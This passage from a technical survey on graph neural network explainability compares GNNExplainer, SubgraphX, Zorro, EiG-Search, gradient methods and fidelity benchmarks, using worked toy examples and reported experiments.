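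To test how much the choice matters in practice, they trained GINs, GCNs and GATv2 models (a later version of the graph attention network) on nine graph-classification datasets. Each combination of dataset and design had 40 models, with two to five layers and ten random seeds. They ranked edges by *integrated gradients*, which raises all the edge weights from 0 to 1 and adds up each edge's gradient along the way. One version applied the weights before the model computed degrees or attention, as in deletion, and the other applied them afterwards, as in suppression. They then removed up to half of the edges, starting with the top-ranked ones, and measured how far the predicted class's logit fell under both deletion and suppression.

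On the GINs, the two interventions gave the same results to within 0.00001, as expected from the proof. On the GCNs and GATv2 models, the relative scores of the two rankings depended on the intervention in 10 of 11 cases. In nine of them, each ranking scored higher under the intervention used to build it. With GCNs on the Mutagenicity data, for example, the deletion-based ranking was ahead by 0.89 under deletion and behind by 0.22 under suppression. A comparison between explainers can therefore reverse depending on the intervention, and many papers don't report which one they used.

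The exception was BA-2Motifs with GCNs, where the effect changed sign with the number of layers and the average was inconclusive. When the two directions of each edge were treated as one unit, the effect was clear there too, and the matching intervention did better in all 11 cases.

GNNExplainer is affected too. Its implementation in PyTorch Geometric multiplies messages after the model has computed its weights, so it searches by suppression, whereas cutting out the chosen subgraph and running the GNN on it tests by deletion. Di Mauro and colleagues kept each GNNExplainer ranking fixed and found that it scored differently under the two interventions in 7 of 11 cases, with five scoring higher under suppression and two under deletion. When they also ran a version of GNNExplainer that searches by deletion, each version did better under its own intervention in only four cases, so matching the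 search to the test helps less reliably here than with integrated gradients.

The right intervention depends on the question. Deletion suits a chemist who wants to know what the model would predict for a graph without a certain bond. Suppression is better for measuring what the message along that bond contributes while the rest of the computation stays the same. Di Mauro and colleagues recommend reporting which one a study used, and trying both when the question doesn't determine the choice.

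### Restarts that disagree

GNNExplainer starts from random mask values, and in the four-edge example those values determined whether gradient descent found $\{a, b\}$ or got stuck at $\{c\}$. Di Mauro and colleagues encountered this problem on real and artificial datasets. When they ran GNNExplainer five times on each graph, with 100 optimisation steps per run, the rankings from different runs were often only weakly correlated.

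Longer runs did not clearly solve the problem. In a separate pilot, they tested step counts of up to 1,600, and none met their standard for a converged ranking. The top-ranked edges still differed substantially between restarts, so they treat all their GNNExplainer results as exploratory.

The experiment doesn't identify the cause. Some runs may have reached poor local minima, as in the four-edge example. Others may have found different subgraphs that preserve the prediction equally well, such as either of two nitro groups. Surplus edges can also vary from run to run, which is how Tai and colleagues explain the disagreement between self-explainable GNNs trained with different seeds.

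If runs of GNNExplainer end with different losses, one can keep the run with the lowest loss. If several runs reach the same low loss with different edges, the prediction probably has more than one sufficient explanation, and showing only one would be misleading. A single run doesn't show how much the answer depends on chance.

### What a cutoff repairs

A cutoff gives every edge a weight of 0 or 1. Only one subgraph is then possible, so the model's prediction on the average graph equals its average prediction. It is therefore worth running the model once more on the final subgraph. If gradient descent has got stuck at $\{c\}$, for example, the soft mask alone might not reveal the problem, but the model's probability of "yes" on the subgraph is only 0.269. The check exposes the bad choice but doesn't find the better subgraph $\{a, b\}$, because the cutoff can only use the ranking that the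 search produced.

Removing fractional weights only partly fixes the mismatch with the training data, because a molecule reduced to three bonds is still unlike the molecules in the training set. In the surrogate experiments, the original GCNs were much less accurate when the annotated edges had full weight and the others had almost none. Corrected fidelity scores are meant to allow for this.

Scale drift also remains a problem with hard masks, since the *NICE* test with correct explanations used masks of 0 and 1. The choice between deleting and silencing edges still matters too, because Di Mauro and colleagues removed edges completely in their tests. For a GCN or an attention network, even a hard mask has two possible outputs, depending on whether edges are deleted or silenced, and the performance loss of a subgraph is well defined only after the experimenter has chosen one.

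A cutoff can make the disagreement between restarts more visible. Suppose two edges score 0.51 and 0.49 in one run and 0.49 and 0.51 in the next. The soft masks are almost identical, but a cutoff that keeps only the higher-scoring edge gives a different explanation in each run.

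## Searching for subgraphs without relaxing them

A search can also treat each node or edge as either in the subgraph or out of it at every step. It then needs no cutoff at the end, and the model never processes a partly included edge. Most such searches also need no gradients, so they work on a model that the user can run but not inspect. However, they either run the model many more times or consider only a small selection of subgraphs.

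### Tree search in SubgraphX

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduced SubgraphX, which uses Monte Carlo tree search to look for the highest-scoring connected subgraph within a limit on the number of nodes. The root of the search tree is the whole graph, and each branch removes one node with all its edges. If a removal splits the graph, SubgraphX keeps only the largest piece. A path ends when the subgraph is small enough.

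At each subgraph, the search considers up to 12 nodes to remove, usually those with the lowest degree. It picks the removal $j$ with the highest value of

$$Q_j + \lambda R_j\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_k C_k}}{1+C_j}$$

Here $R_j$ is the score of the subgraph that the removal leaves, $C_j$ is the number of earlier visits to that branch, and $Q_j$ is the average score of the final subgraphs those visits reached. The constant $\lambda$, set to 5 or 10, controls how much the search favours branches it has rarely tried. Suppose there are two candidates, nodes $x$ and $y$, and $\lambda = 5$:

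| Node to remove | Visits | Average final score $Q$ | Immediate score $R$ | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| $y$ | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 1.80 |

The search removes $y$, although $x$ has done better so far, and continues down to a small subgraph. If that subgraph scores 0.6, the average for $y$ rises to 0.45. The totals are then 1.62 for $x$ and 1.57 for $y$, so the search removes $x$ the next time it reaches this point. After 20 paths, SubgraphX returns the best of the final subgraphs.

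This search can return to a subgraph and try a different deletion, unlike one that deletes one node at a time and never goes back. But 20 paths cover a tiny part of the tree, so SubgraphX may miss the best subgraph. In a test on 50 molecules, considering high-degree nodes first cut the time from 107 to 22 seconds per graph but also lowered fidelity from 0.66 to 0.61.

### What the Shapley score measures

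SubgraphX scores each subgraph by its *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory that divides a payoff among players according to their average contributions. The candidate subgraph $G_S$ is one player, and every other node is a player of its own. The payoff $f$ is the model's probability for the predicted class. If $P$ is the set of players, the score is

$$\phi(G_S) = \sum_{T \subseteq P \setminus \{G_S\}} \frac{|T|!\,(|P|-|T|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\big[f(T \cup \{G_S\}) - f(T)\big]$$

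Each $T$ is a coalition of other players, and the bracketed term is what the subgraph adds to that coalition. The weight is the probability that exactly the players in $T$ come before $G_S$ in a random ordering. For a model with $L$ layers, SubgraphX leaves out nodes more than $L$ hops from the subgraph. It then averages over 100 sampled coalitions, running the model twice for each.

The same calculation works with edges as players. In the four-edge example, with logit $z = -2 + 5ab + c$, it gives these values:

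| Subgraph | "Yes" on the subgraph alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.119 | 0.377 |
| $c$ | 0.269 | 0.110 |
| $ac$ | 0.269 | 0.506 |
| $ab$ | 0.953 | 0.773 |
| $abc$ | 0.982 | 0.863 |

With a limit of two edges, the Shapley value and the performance loss both select $\{a, b\}$. With a limit of one, the loss selects $c$ and the Shapley value selects $a$ or $b$. On $a$ alone, the model is no more likely to answer "yes" than on the empty graph, but the Shapley value also credits $a$ for what it adds to coalitions that contain $b$.

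The Shapley value mixes sufficiency with necessity. The bracket compares the subgraph alone with nothing when the coalition is empty, and it is the drop from removing the subgraph, as in Fid+, when the coalition contains all the other players. A high average therefore doesn't guarantee that the subgraph preserves the prediction.

Yuan and colleagues justify the score by four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies. For example, interchangeable players get equal shares, and a player that never changes the payoff gets nothing. The axioms concern how to divide one payoff among one set of players. SubgraphX, however, compares scores from different games, because each candidate subgraph merges different nodes into a single player. No axiom implies that the subgraph with the highest score is the best explanation.

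SubgraphX leaves a node out by setting its features to zero and keeping its edges, so the model runs on the original graph structure rather than on the subgraph itself. It keeps the edges because GNNs are sensitive to changes in structure. In a molecule whose node features encode the element, zeroing them creates atoms of no element, which don't occur in the training data.

On the 50 molecules, which averaged 25 atoms, SubgraphX took 78 seconds per explanation and GNNExplainer took 16. SubgraphX's Fid+ was 0.55, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer. Fid+ favours SubgraphX because SubgraphX's score includes the effect of removing the subgraph, while GNNExplainer's loss covers only sufficiency. Yuan and colleagues also report an 11-fold speed-up from leaving out distant nodes, but nearly all of it comes from drawing 100 coalitions per subgraph instead of 1,000. SubgraphX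 is still a common baseline, and Verma and colleagues used it as theirs in 2026.

Shapley values can sometimes be computed without sampling. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, computed exact values for the atoms of a 30-atom molecule with 7,693 runs of the model instead of about a billion. Their method, GraphSHAP-IQ, splits the output into *Möbius interactions*, each of which is what a group of atoms contributes jointly, beyond the contributions of its smaller subgroups. If the readout and the output layer are linear, a group that doesn't fit into any single node's $L$-hop neighbourhood has an interaction of zero, because a node's final vector depends only on that neighbourhood. The number of runs still grows exponentially with the size of the neighbourhoods.

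The logit in the four-edge example has this form, with an interaction of 5 for $a$ and $b$ together and 1 for $c$. Shapley values split the 5 equally, giving 2.5, 2.5 and 1, which hides that neither $a$ nor $b$ contributes without the other. The interactions keep that information, but choosing a subgraph from them is still a separate step.

### Zorro and the test with random noise

Zorro, which Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021), in *ZORRO*, designed for node classification, works with a tolerance instead of a size limit. It selects nodes and feature columns, and fills in everything else with random values from the dataset. Its score is the probability that the predicted class survives:

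$$\mathcal{F}(S) = P_Z\big[\hat y\big(X \odot M + Z \odot (1-M)\big) = \hat y(X)\big]$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class, $X$ holds the original features and $Z$ the random ones. The mask $M$ is 1 for the selected features of the selected nodes and 0 elsewhere. The search has three steps:

1. Score each node with all its features revealed, and each feature with all nodes revealed. Start with the best one.
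2. Test the ten highest-ranked remaining nodes and the ten highest-ranked remaining features, and add whichever gives the highest score.
3. Repeat step 2 until the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which was 0.85 or 0.98 in the main experiments.

The noise rules out some accidental explanations. For example, the earlier model predicts "yes" when the values from two neighbours, +1 and −1, add up to zero. Setting both to zero preserves the "yes", so the empty explanation would pass a test that replaces missing values with zeros. If each missing value is instead +1 or −1 at random, the empty explanation scores only 0.5, as does either neighbour alone. Both neighbours together score 1, and Zorro returns both.

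Selecting everything always scores 1, so the search always stops, and the explanation it returns meets the threshold. It may not be the smallest explanation that does, which is NP-hard to find. In the four-edge example, the greedy rule applied to edges would select $c$ first and keep it even after $a$ and $b$ had made it unnecessary. A final round of deletions would remove it. *ATEX-CF* includes such a round for counterfactuals, undoing edge changes one by one until undoing any of the rest would restore the original prediction.

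The guarantee also applies only to the noise that Zorro drew. With a threshold of 0.98 and 100 draws per score, the finished explanations scored 0.96 or 0.97 on average. On one citation network, with only ten draws, the average was 0.88. Choosing the best of up to 20 noisy estimates favours candidates that scored high by chance. A prediction that stays the same under noise can also still change when the unselected features are set to zero. When Funke and colleagues tested this at the 0.98 threshold, 87–91% of the GIN predictions stayed the same, compared with 98–100% for three other designs.

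Zorro randomizes node features but doesn't change edges, so if all nodes have identical features, as in BA-2Motifs, the random values equal the original ones and the empty explanation passes. Funke and colleagues therefore used BA-Community, whose nodes have varied features, as their artificial test set. There, 95% of the nodes Zorro selected at the lower threshold belonged to the correct house, compared with 72% for SubgraphX and 40% for GNNExplainer. But plain gradients reached 87%, and 94% on a network that had barely begun training and classified no house node correctly. A good score on this test is weak evidence that an explainer describes what the model has learned.

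Zorro can also look for alternative explanations by repeating the search without the nodes or features it has already used. About half of 300 nodes in real citation networks had between two and ten separate explanations at the 0.85 threshold.

### EiG-Search and its nested subgraphs

EiG-Search saves time by ranking the edges once. It scores each edge by how much the model's output drops when that edge's weight goes from 1 to 0, which needs no backpropagation. The *EiG-Search* paper calls this score a "linear gradient", the slope of a straight line between the two outputs. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* points out that, for a single edge, it is the same as *occlusion*, an old technique that removes one part of the input and measures the effect.

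The search then tests the top two edges, the top three and so on, up to all but one, and returns the subgraph with the largest difference between Fid+ and Fid−. A graph with 30 edges requires 87 runs: one on the whole graph, 30 to score the edges, and two for each of the 28 candidates. The number of runs grows linearly with the number of edges, though each run takes longer on a larger graph.

In the four-edge example, the scores are 0.713 for $a$ and $b$, 0.029 for $c$ and 0 for $d$. Taking the highest-scoring edges gives the best subgraphs of sizes 2 and 3, but not the best subgraph of size 1, which is $\{c\}$. Any ranking that gives $\{a, b\}$ at size 2 cannot also give $\{c\}$ at size 1, because its top edge must be $a$ or $b$.

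Redundant evidence causes a worse problem. If a molecule has two nitro groups and either is enough for the prediction, deleting any single bond barely changes the prediction. The bonds in both groups then score about as low as irrelevant ones, and a complete group may appear in the ranking only after many irrelevant bonds.

GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and several gradient methods all improved when *EiG-Search* used the same search to choose their explanation size separately for each graph. This was expected, because the evaluation used the same difference between Fid+ and Fid− that the search maximises. EiG-Search still scored higher, which suggests that occlusion ranked the edges better. It took 0.14 seconds per explanation on the Mutagenicity data, compared with 1.44 seconds for GNNExplainer.

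### When a plain gradient is enough

If removing edges one at a time works this well, a score that takes even less compute might work too. A single backward pass gives the gradient of the output with respect to every edge weight. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, presented in August 2025, examines when GNNExplainer's few hundred updates add anything to these gradients.

For a one-layer linear GNN, relaxed masks add nothing to the choice of edges, because GNNExplainer's objective selects the edges that contribute positively. For deeper models, the paper proves a result about one edge at a time, with the others held fixed. The best mask value is 1 if raising the edge's weight increases the logit at every value between 0 and 1, and 0 if it always decreases the logit. In both cases, the sign of the gradient on the original graph is enough to determine the best value.

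The experiments compared GNNExplainer's masks with a mask that keeps every edge whose gradient is positive. On a task where a one-layer linear model decides whether a node has more red or blue neighbours, the average cosine similarity was 0.998, where 1 means identical up to scale. With a four-layer model that predicts a node's distance from the nearest infected node, it was 0.847. The second figure is hard to interpret by itself because a mask of random values between 0 and 1 has a similarity of about 0.87 to a mask that keeps every edge, and about 0.61 to one that keeps half.

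A more direct test checked whether the gradient changed sign as each edge's weight went from 1 to 0. The models were GCNs, attention networks and GINs with one to five layers. In node classification, the gradient changed sign for only a small percentage of edges. It did so for almost all edges in graph classification, where the condition in the proof therefore rarely holds.

A plain gradient is therefore a reasonable substitute for mask optimisation in node classification, especially with shallow models. It can even do better, as in the four-edge example, where the gradient on the full graph ranks the edges correctly but mask optimisation gets stuck at $\{c\}$ when the mask values start near zero.

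A size limit requires the gradients' magnitudes as well as their signs, since $a$, $b$ and $c$ all have positive gradients. If a molecule has two redundant nitro groups, the gradients, like occlusion scores, can be close to zero for every bond in both groups. Mask optimisation is more likely to find these bonds because it also computes gradients on graphs where both groups are weakened.

### Scoring a subgraph by its walks

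Gradients and occlusion score each edge separately. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) scores a whole subgraph by the *walks* inside it. A walk is a sequence of nodes, one for each layer, along which information travels to the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an existing method, divides the output among all the walks, and the subgraph's relevance is the sum of the shares of the walks that stay inside it.

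For example, in the three-node chain $a$–$b$–$c$ with features 1, 2 and 4, the value at $a$ after two layers of simple sums is 10. Two walks from $a$ contribute 1 each, two from $b$ contribute 2 each, and one from $c$ contributes 4. The subgraph $\{a, b\}$ excludes only the walk from $c$, so its relevance is 6, which is also the value at $a$ after deleting the edge $b$–$c$. The two agree because the model is linear. In a nonlinear GNN, the relevance is computed from a run on the whole graph and can differ from the output on the subgraph, so it can't replace the performance loss.

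Listing the walks is slow because their number grows as $|S|^L$ for a subgraph with $|S|$ nodes and a model with $L$ layers. Xiong and colleagues instead add up the contributions at each node before passing them back to the previous layer. In the chain, the backward pass starts with 1 at $a$. One layer back, $a$ and $b$ each hold 1, and another layer back each holds 2. Multiplying by the features gives $2 \times 1 + 2 \times 2 = 6$. This reduces the computation to $O(L|S|^2)$. For five-node subgraphs in BA-2Motifs, the time fell from 224 to 4 milliseconds with a three-layer GIN, and from 142 seconds to 10 milliseconds with a seven-layer one.

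sGNN-LRP takes little compute to score each subgraph, but it doesn't reduce the number of possible subgraphs. Xiong and colleagues add one node at a time, so their search can still miss a pair of nodes that matter only together. sGNN-LRP also needs access to the model's weights and internal values.

### Comparing the costs

Published running times vary too much to show which search takes the least computation. SubgraphX took 78 seconds per explanation in its own paper, 420 seconds in the *EiG-Search* tests and 4,895 seconds on BA-Community, where Zorro took 7 to 15 seconds. The number of model runs is easier to compare. The figures in the table are for a graph with 25 nodes and 30 edges unless otherwise noted.

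| Method | Model runs per explanation | Access to the model | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six-edge subgraphs | 593,775 | outputs only | lowest loss at that size |
| GNNExplainer | 300 forward, 300 backward | gradients | none |
| PGExplainer | 1, after training | node vectors, and gradients in training | none |
| Plain edge gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | gradients | none in general |
| SubgraphX, down to five nodes | up to 43,800 for the first of 20 paths | outputs only | connected, within the size limit |
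| GraphSHAP-IQ | 7,693 for one 30-atom molecule | node vectors, linear readout and output layer | exact Shapley values |
| Zorro | 100 per candidate, up to 2,000 per added element | outputs only | passes the noise test on the draws used |
| EiG-Search | 87 | outputs only | best of 28 nested subgraphs by Fid+ minus Fid− |
| sGNN-LRP, greedy choice of five nodes | 115 forward and backward | weights and internal values | exact relevance of each subgraph tested |

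The figure for Zorro excludes its initial ranking, which can take more runs than the rest of the search. In the citation network Cora, a node's neighbourhood has 41 nodes on average and each node has 1,433 features, so the ranking takes about 147,000 runs. SubgraphX can reuse scores when later paths pass through the same subgraphs, but each new subgraph requires another 200 runs.

Only the exhaustive search guarantees the lowest loss, and there is little reason to use anything else on a computation graph as small as ten edges. It covers every subgraph of such a graph in 1,024 runs, far fewer than SubgraphX may use on one path through the 25-node graph.

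## What a small subgraph with a low loss shows about the model

Even an exhaustive search shows only that no other subgraph within the budget has a lower loss. It doesn't show whether the model relied on the winning subgraph when it processed the whole graph, because the loss depends only on the model's output after the rest of the graph is removed. In Schlichtkrull and colleagues' colour-counting test, the GNN had to count every red and blue edge, yet keeping only a single red edge preserved its answer.

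Researchers usually check an explanation by comparing it with a planted motif or by computing a fidelity score. An explanation can pass either check without describing how the model works, and an accurate explanation can fail.

### Recovering a planted motif

A low AUC can mean that the explainer is bad, or that it accurately explains a model that doesn't use the whole motif. For this reason, *Measuring What Matters* rejects planted motifs as a test.

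A high AUC is better evidence, because a post-hoc explainer never receives the annotations. But the explainer may still find the motif from the structure of the graph alone. In Funke and colleagues' tests, plain gradients mostly picked nodes from the correct house even on a barely trained network. An explainer that favours dense patterns would find a grid attached to a tree whatever the model computed. Running the explainer on an untrained copy of the model shows how much of the AUC comes from the graph alone.

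### Grading a method on what it minimised

GNNExplainer's loss and Fid− both fall whenever the subgraph gives the predicted label a higher probability. Kosan and colleagues cite this as one reason GNNExplainer does well on sufficiency in their benchmark. A good Fid− therefore shows that the search worked, but can't show that it had the right objective.

Fidelity scores also depend on the model's output for unfamiliar inputs, so they sometimes rank completely random explainers above ones whose output matches the annotations, as Zheng, Shirani and colleagues found in *F-Fidelity* (2024).

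### Robust Fidelity and F-Fidelity

Robust Fidelity, an earlier correction that Zheng and colleagues build on, removes only a random part of the explanation or of the remaining graph. The user sets two fractions, $\alpha^+$ and $\alpha^-$. For a graph with label $y$, the scores are

$$\text{RFid}^+ = \mathbf{1}[f(G) = y] - P\big(f(G^+) = y\big), \qquad \text{RFid}^- = \mathbf{1}[f(G) = y] - P\big(f(G^-) = y\big)$$

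where $f(G)$ is the predicted class, $G^+$ is the graph after removing a random share $\alpha^+$ of the explanation's edges, and $G^-$ is the graph after removing a random share $\alpha^-$ of the other edges. The probabilities are over the random removals. With both fractions set to 1, these are the ordinary fidelity scores that count changes of class.

In the four-edge example, with logit $z = -2 + 5ab + c$ and both fractions at one half, the scores are:

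| Explanation | Fid− | Fid+ | RFid− | RFid+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $ab$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $ac$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Fid+ is the same for both explanations, because removing either pair turns the answer into "no". RFid+ is higher for the path $\{a, b\}$, because removing either edge changes the answer, while in $\{a, c\}$ only removing $a$ does.

Zheng and colleagues see two remaining problems. The model may be unreliable even after a small removal, and a fixed share of a large explanation is still a lot of edges. F-Fidelity deals with the first by fine-tuning a copy of the model on inputs with up to a share $\beta$ of their elements randomly removed. It deals with the second by never removing more than that during the test. For a graph with $M$ edges and an explanation with $s$ edges, the fractions become

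$$\alpha^+ = \min\Big(\alpha_0^+, \frac{\beta M}{s}\Big), \qquad \alpha^- = \min\Big(\alpha_0^-, \frac{\beta M}{M-s}\Big)$$

where $\alpha_0^+$ and $\alpha_0^-$ are the user's original choices. Take a graph with 30 edges, a six-edge explanation, original fractions of one half and $\beta = 0.1$. Robust Fidelity would remove 3 of the explanation's edges for one score and 12 of the other 24 for the other. F-Fidelity removes 3 in each case.

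The removals during fine-tuning don't depend on any explainer, so the same tuned model works for every explainer. An older method, ROAR, removes the features each explainer marked and retrains the model on the resulting inputs, so the pattern of removals can reveal the class.

To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues degraded good explainers step by step with random noise, so they knew the correct ranking. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier scores. They also show that, for a faithful explainer, F-Fidelity stays constant over certain ranges of mask size, which can be used to infer how large the explanation should be. But the experiments used images, time series and text, so they support using F-Fidelity on graphs only indirectly. The tuned copy is also a different model from the original, and training on molecules with missing bonds may lead it to rely on different evidence.

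### GNNX-Bench and the agreement between runs

GNNX-Bench, the 2023 benchmark by Kosan and colleagues, compared seven factual and four counterfactual explainers. One test ran each factual explainer three times on the same GCN with different random seeds. Another compared explanations of a GCN with explanations of other GNN designs. Each explanation had ten edges, and agreement between two explanations is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. RCExplainer is a trained explainer designed to resist noise.

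| Dataset | GNNExplainer, same GCN | GNNExplainer, GCN and GIN | RCExplainer, same GCN | RCExplainer, GCN and GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.46–0.47 | 0.42 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.52 |
| Proteins | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.41 |
| IMDB-B (film actors) | 0.18–0.19 | 0.17 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.33 |

GNNExplainer's explanations of two different models differed about as much as its explanations from two runs on the same model. Someone who compared one run on each model could easily mistake the randomness of the search for a difference in what the models had learned. RCExplainer's explanations agreed clearly less when the model changed, so they carry information about the particular model.

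The edges GNNExplainer selected changed between runs, but their sufficiency barely did. Kosan and colleagues conclude that many predictions have several explanations of similar quality, so any single explanation is incomplete.

Kosan and colleagues also deleted the explanatory subgraphs from the graphs and trained new GNNs on what was left. The new models were often about as accurate as the original, which the researchers take as a sign that explainers capture only some of the signals a GNN has learned. That doesn't quite follow, since a new model can learn to use evidence that the old one ignored. The experiment shows that the data contain redundant evidence, but not whether the original GNN used it.

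### Testing the order of deletions

*Measuring What Matters*, from July 2026, is a much larger comparison. It covers eight explainers and ten tasks, with one node-prediction task and one edge-prediction task for each of five datasets. The models are two-layer GCNs and attention networks, and the explainers produced about two million explanations.

The paper measures faithfulness with a score called *pertinence*. It deletes edges one at a time in the explainer's order until the prediction changes or 100 edges are gone, then repeats the deletions in random orders. The score is the share of steps at which the explainer's order has lowered the model's output more than the random order has. The paper treats 0.5 as chance level.

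| Edge pertinence | GNNExplainer | GraphMask | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node classification | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Node regression | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Edge classification | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Edge regression | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

On this test, GNNExplainer's edge rankings were barely distinguishable from random ones, and simple gradient methods did far better. GNNExplainer did well on node features, scoring 0.90 in node classification compared with 0.94 for the gradient methods. The edge results were also closer when measured by the number of deletions needed to change the prediction, which in node classification averaged 43 for GNNExplainer and 37 for integrated gradients.

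The paper attributes the low scores to GNNExplainer's lack of access to the model's internals, but GNNExplainer does use the model's gradients. A likelier reason is that it optimises the output on a subgraph alone, while pertinence measures the effect of removing a few edges from the whole graph. Gradients at the full graph measure almost exactly this effect. Optimising on the subgraph alone also gives GNNExplainer its advantage on Fid−.

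A score of 0.5 also needs careful interpretation, because even a perfect ranking may score no higher. In the four-edge example, deleting $a$ changes the answer immediately, so the comparison covers a single step. A random order that starts with $a$ or $b$ does equally well, and the score counts ties as failures. The correct ranking therefore beats only the half of random orders that start with $c$ or $d$. *Measuring What Matters* acknowledges that ties can push scores below 0.5.

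### Training new models on explanations

In February 2026, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proposed a test that uses explanations as training material. If an explanation identifies what truly determines the label, a GNN that concentrates on it should cope better with unfamiliar graphs. The test has four steps:

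1. Divide a dataset into quarters by some property, such as molecular weight, and train an ordinary GNN on one quarter.
2. Run an explainer, find the connected pattern it selects most often, and mark every node in the training graphs that belongs to a copy of this pattern.
3. Train a second GNN on the same quarter with a penalty on the gradients of all unmarked nodes, which pushes it to rely on the marked ones.
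4. Compare the two GNNs on the other quarters.

The Explanation Generalization Score (EGS) is the percentage by which the second GNN's balanced accuracy exceeds the first's. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracies on each class. Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 models on two artificial and two molecular datasets, with eight explainers and four GNN designs.

The first experiments used the known or expert-annotated explanations as guidance. In the main results, attention networks gained in all 32 combinations of dataset, property and training quarter, by 0.01% to 10.58%. However, each figure is the best of three results, one for each test quarter. If the guidance had no effect and the three differences were independent noise, the best of them would still be positive seven times in eight.

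On MUTAG, with quarters based on molecular weight, most explainers produced far smaller gains than the annotations did, and multiplying gradients by inputs made the second GNN worse in two quarters. On an artificial dataset with triangles as motifs, many explainers scored exactly zero. Their most common pattern was a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere, so the procedure marked every node and the second GNN trained like the first. The zeros are therefore due to the procedure at least as much as to the explainers.

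EGS measures whether an explanation identifies the true cause of the label, which the explained model may not use. If a GNN recognises mutagens by a harmless group that happens to be common among them, an accurate explanation of its predictions would highlight that group and get a low score. This scoring suits a chemist looking for the cause of toxicity but not someone auditing the model.

### When the rest of the graph comes back

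A more direct way to test a sufficient subgraph is to put some of the missing parts back. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* uses this idea to separate two kinds of explanation. A *trivial explanation* is a subgraph that preserves the prediction when no smaller subgraph does, which is what the size-minimising objective asks for. A *prime implicant explanation* $R$ preserves it on every graph between $R$ and the input:

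$$f(R') = f(G) \quad \text{for all } R \subseteq R' \subseteq G$$

and no smaller part of $R$ has this property. Here a subgraph can leave out nodes as well as edges.

Consider a classifier that answers "yes" if a graph has no isolated nodes, and give it a triangle. A single edge with its two end nodes preserves the "yes", so it is a trivial explanation. If the third node comes back without its edges, it is isolated and the answer becomes "no". A prime implicant explanation therefore needs two edges, which together touch all three nodes. A different classifier, which answers "yes" if a graph has any edge at all, gives this comparison:

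| Classifier | Trivial explanation of the triangle | Prime implicant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Has an edge | any one edge | any one edge |
| Has no isolated node | any one edge | any two edges |

The trivial explanations are the same for both classifiers, so we can't tell from them which one made the prediction. They can also mislead. Suppose the graph has three nodes and only the first two are joined. The second classifier outputs "no" because the third node is isolated. But any node is isolated in a subgraph that contains only that node, so the first node is as good a trivial explanation as the third.

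The two kinds of explanation coincide if the model outputs "yes" whenever a certain pattern occurs, because adding edges and nodes can't remove the pattern. A smallest sufficient subgraph then guarantees the output. Researchers often assume that molecules work this way. But the condition is about the trained model, and a GNN can learn to count or compare even when a motif determines the label.

When a graph contains evidence against a prediction, a subgraph that preserves the prediction may not be a prime implicant explanation. Suppose the four-edge model has an extra edge $e$ that lowers the logit by 3.5. On the whole graph, $z = 0.5$ and the answer is "yes". The path $\{a, b\}$ preserves this answer with $z = 3$, but adding $e$ gives $z = -0.5$ and "no". The prime implicant explanation is $\{a, b, c\}$, since $a$ and $b$ outweigh $e$ only with the weak evidence from $c$. However, $\{a,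 b\}$ does well on both ordinary fidelity scores if they count only changes of class.

Prime implicant explanations are intractable to find in general and can be very large. For the classifier that detects isolated nodes, they need at least $n/2$ edges on a graph with $n$ nodes. They also don't guarantee necessity. If the model outputs "yes" whenever there is an edge, removing one edge from a triangle doesn't change the output.

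*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* also proves that several self-explainable models, including GSAT, reach their lowest loss exactly when they return trivial explanations. The proof assumes perfect accuracy, scores at their extreme values, and a predicting part that would label any whole graph correctly. In practice, the predicting part learns only from the subgraphs it receives, so the last assumption may not hold, and the training loss then allows a worse outcome.

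### Subgraphs that only signal the label

Huang and colleagues prove that an explainer can be optimal under an information-bottleneck objective even if its explanations only encode the label. They start with any optimal explainer and replace each input's explanation with one drawn at random from the explanations of graphs with the same label. The new explanation predicts the label as well as before, has the same average size, and carries no more information about the input. It is therefore also optimal, although it depends on the input only through the label.

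This argument doesn't require the borrowed subgraph to occur in the input. But a real explainer can select only parts of the input, so it can use a code on every graph only if every graph contains suitable pieces. In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) call such pieces an *anchor set*, meaning a set of nodes, one for each class, that are all present in every graph.

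In their example, each graph contains red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node that are connected to nothing. The label is 1 if there are more blue nodes than red ones and 0 otherwise. The selecting part of a self-explainable GNN can count the colours, then pass on only the violet node if there are more blue nodes and only the green node otherwise. The predicting part outputs 1 for violet and 0 for green. This model is always right, but its explanation never includes a red or blue node.

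Azzolin and colleagues prove that this solution achieves the lowest possible average loss in GSAT, SMGNN, GMT-lin and two other designs. The proof assumes that the graph determines the label, that the scores take only their extreme values, and that the explanation contains at least one node. The prediction loss is zero because every answer is right and certain. The size or information penalty is as low as it can be because only one node is selected. In GSAT with a prior of 0.7, that node adds 0.357 to the penalty before weighting, while an explanation listing 40 blue nodes would add 14.3. Training therefore favours the useless explanation. Swapping green and violet gives an equally good model with the opposite explanations.

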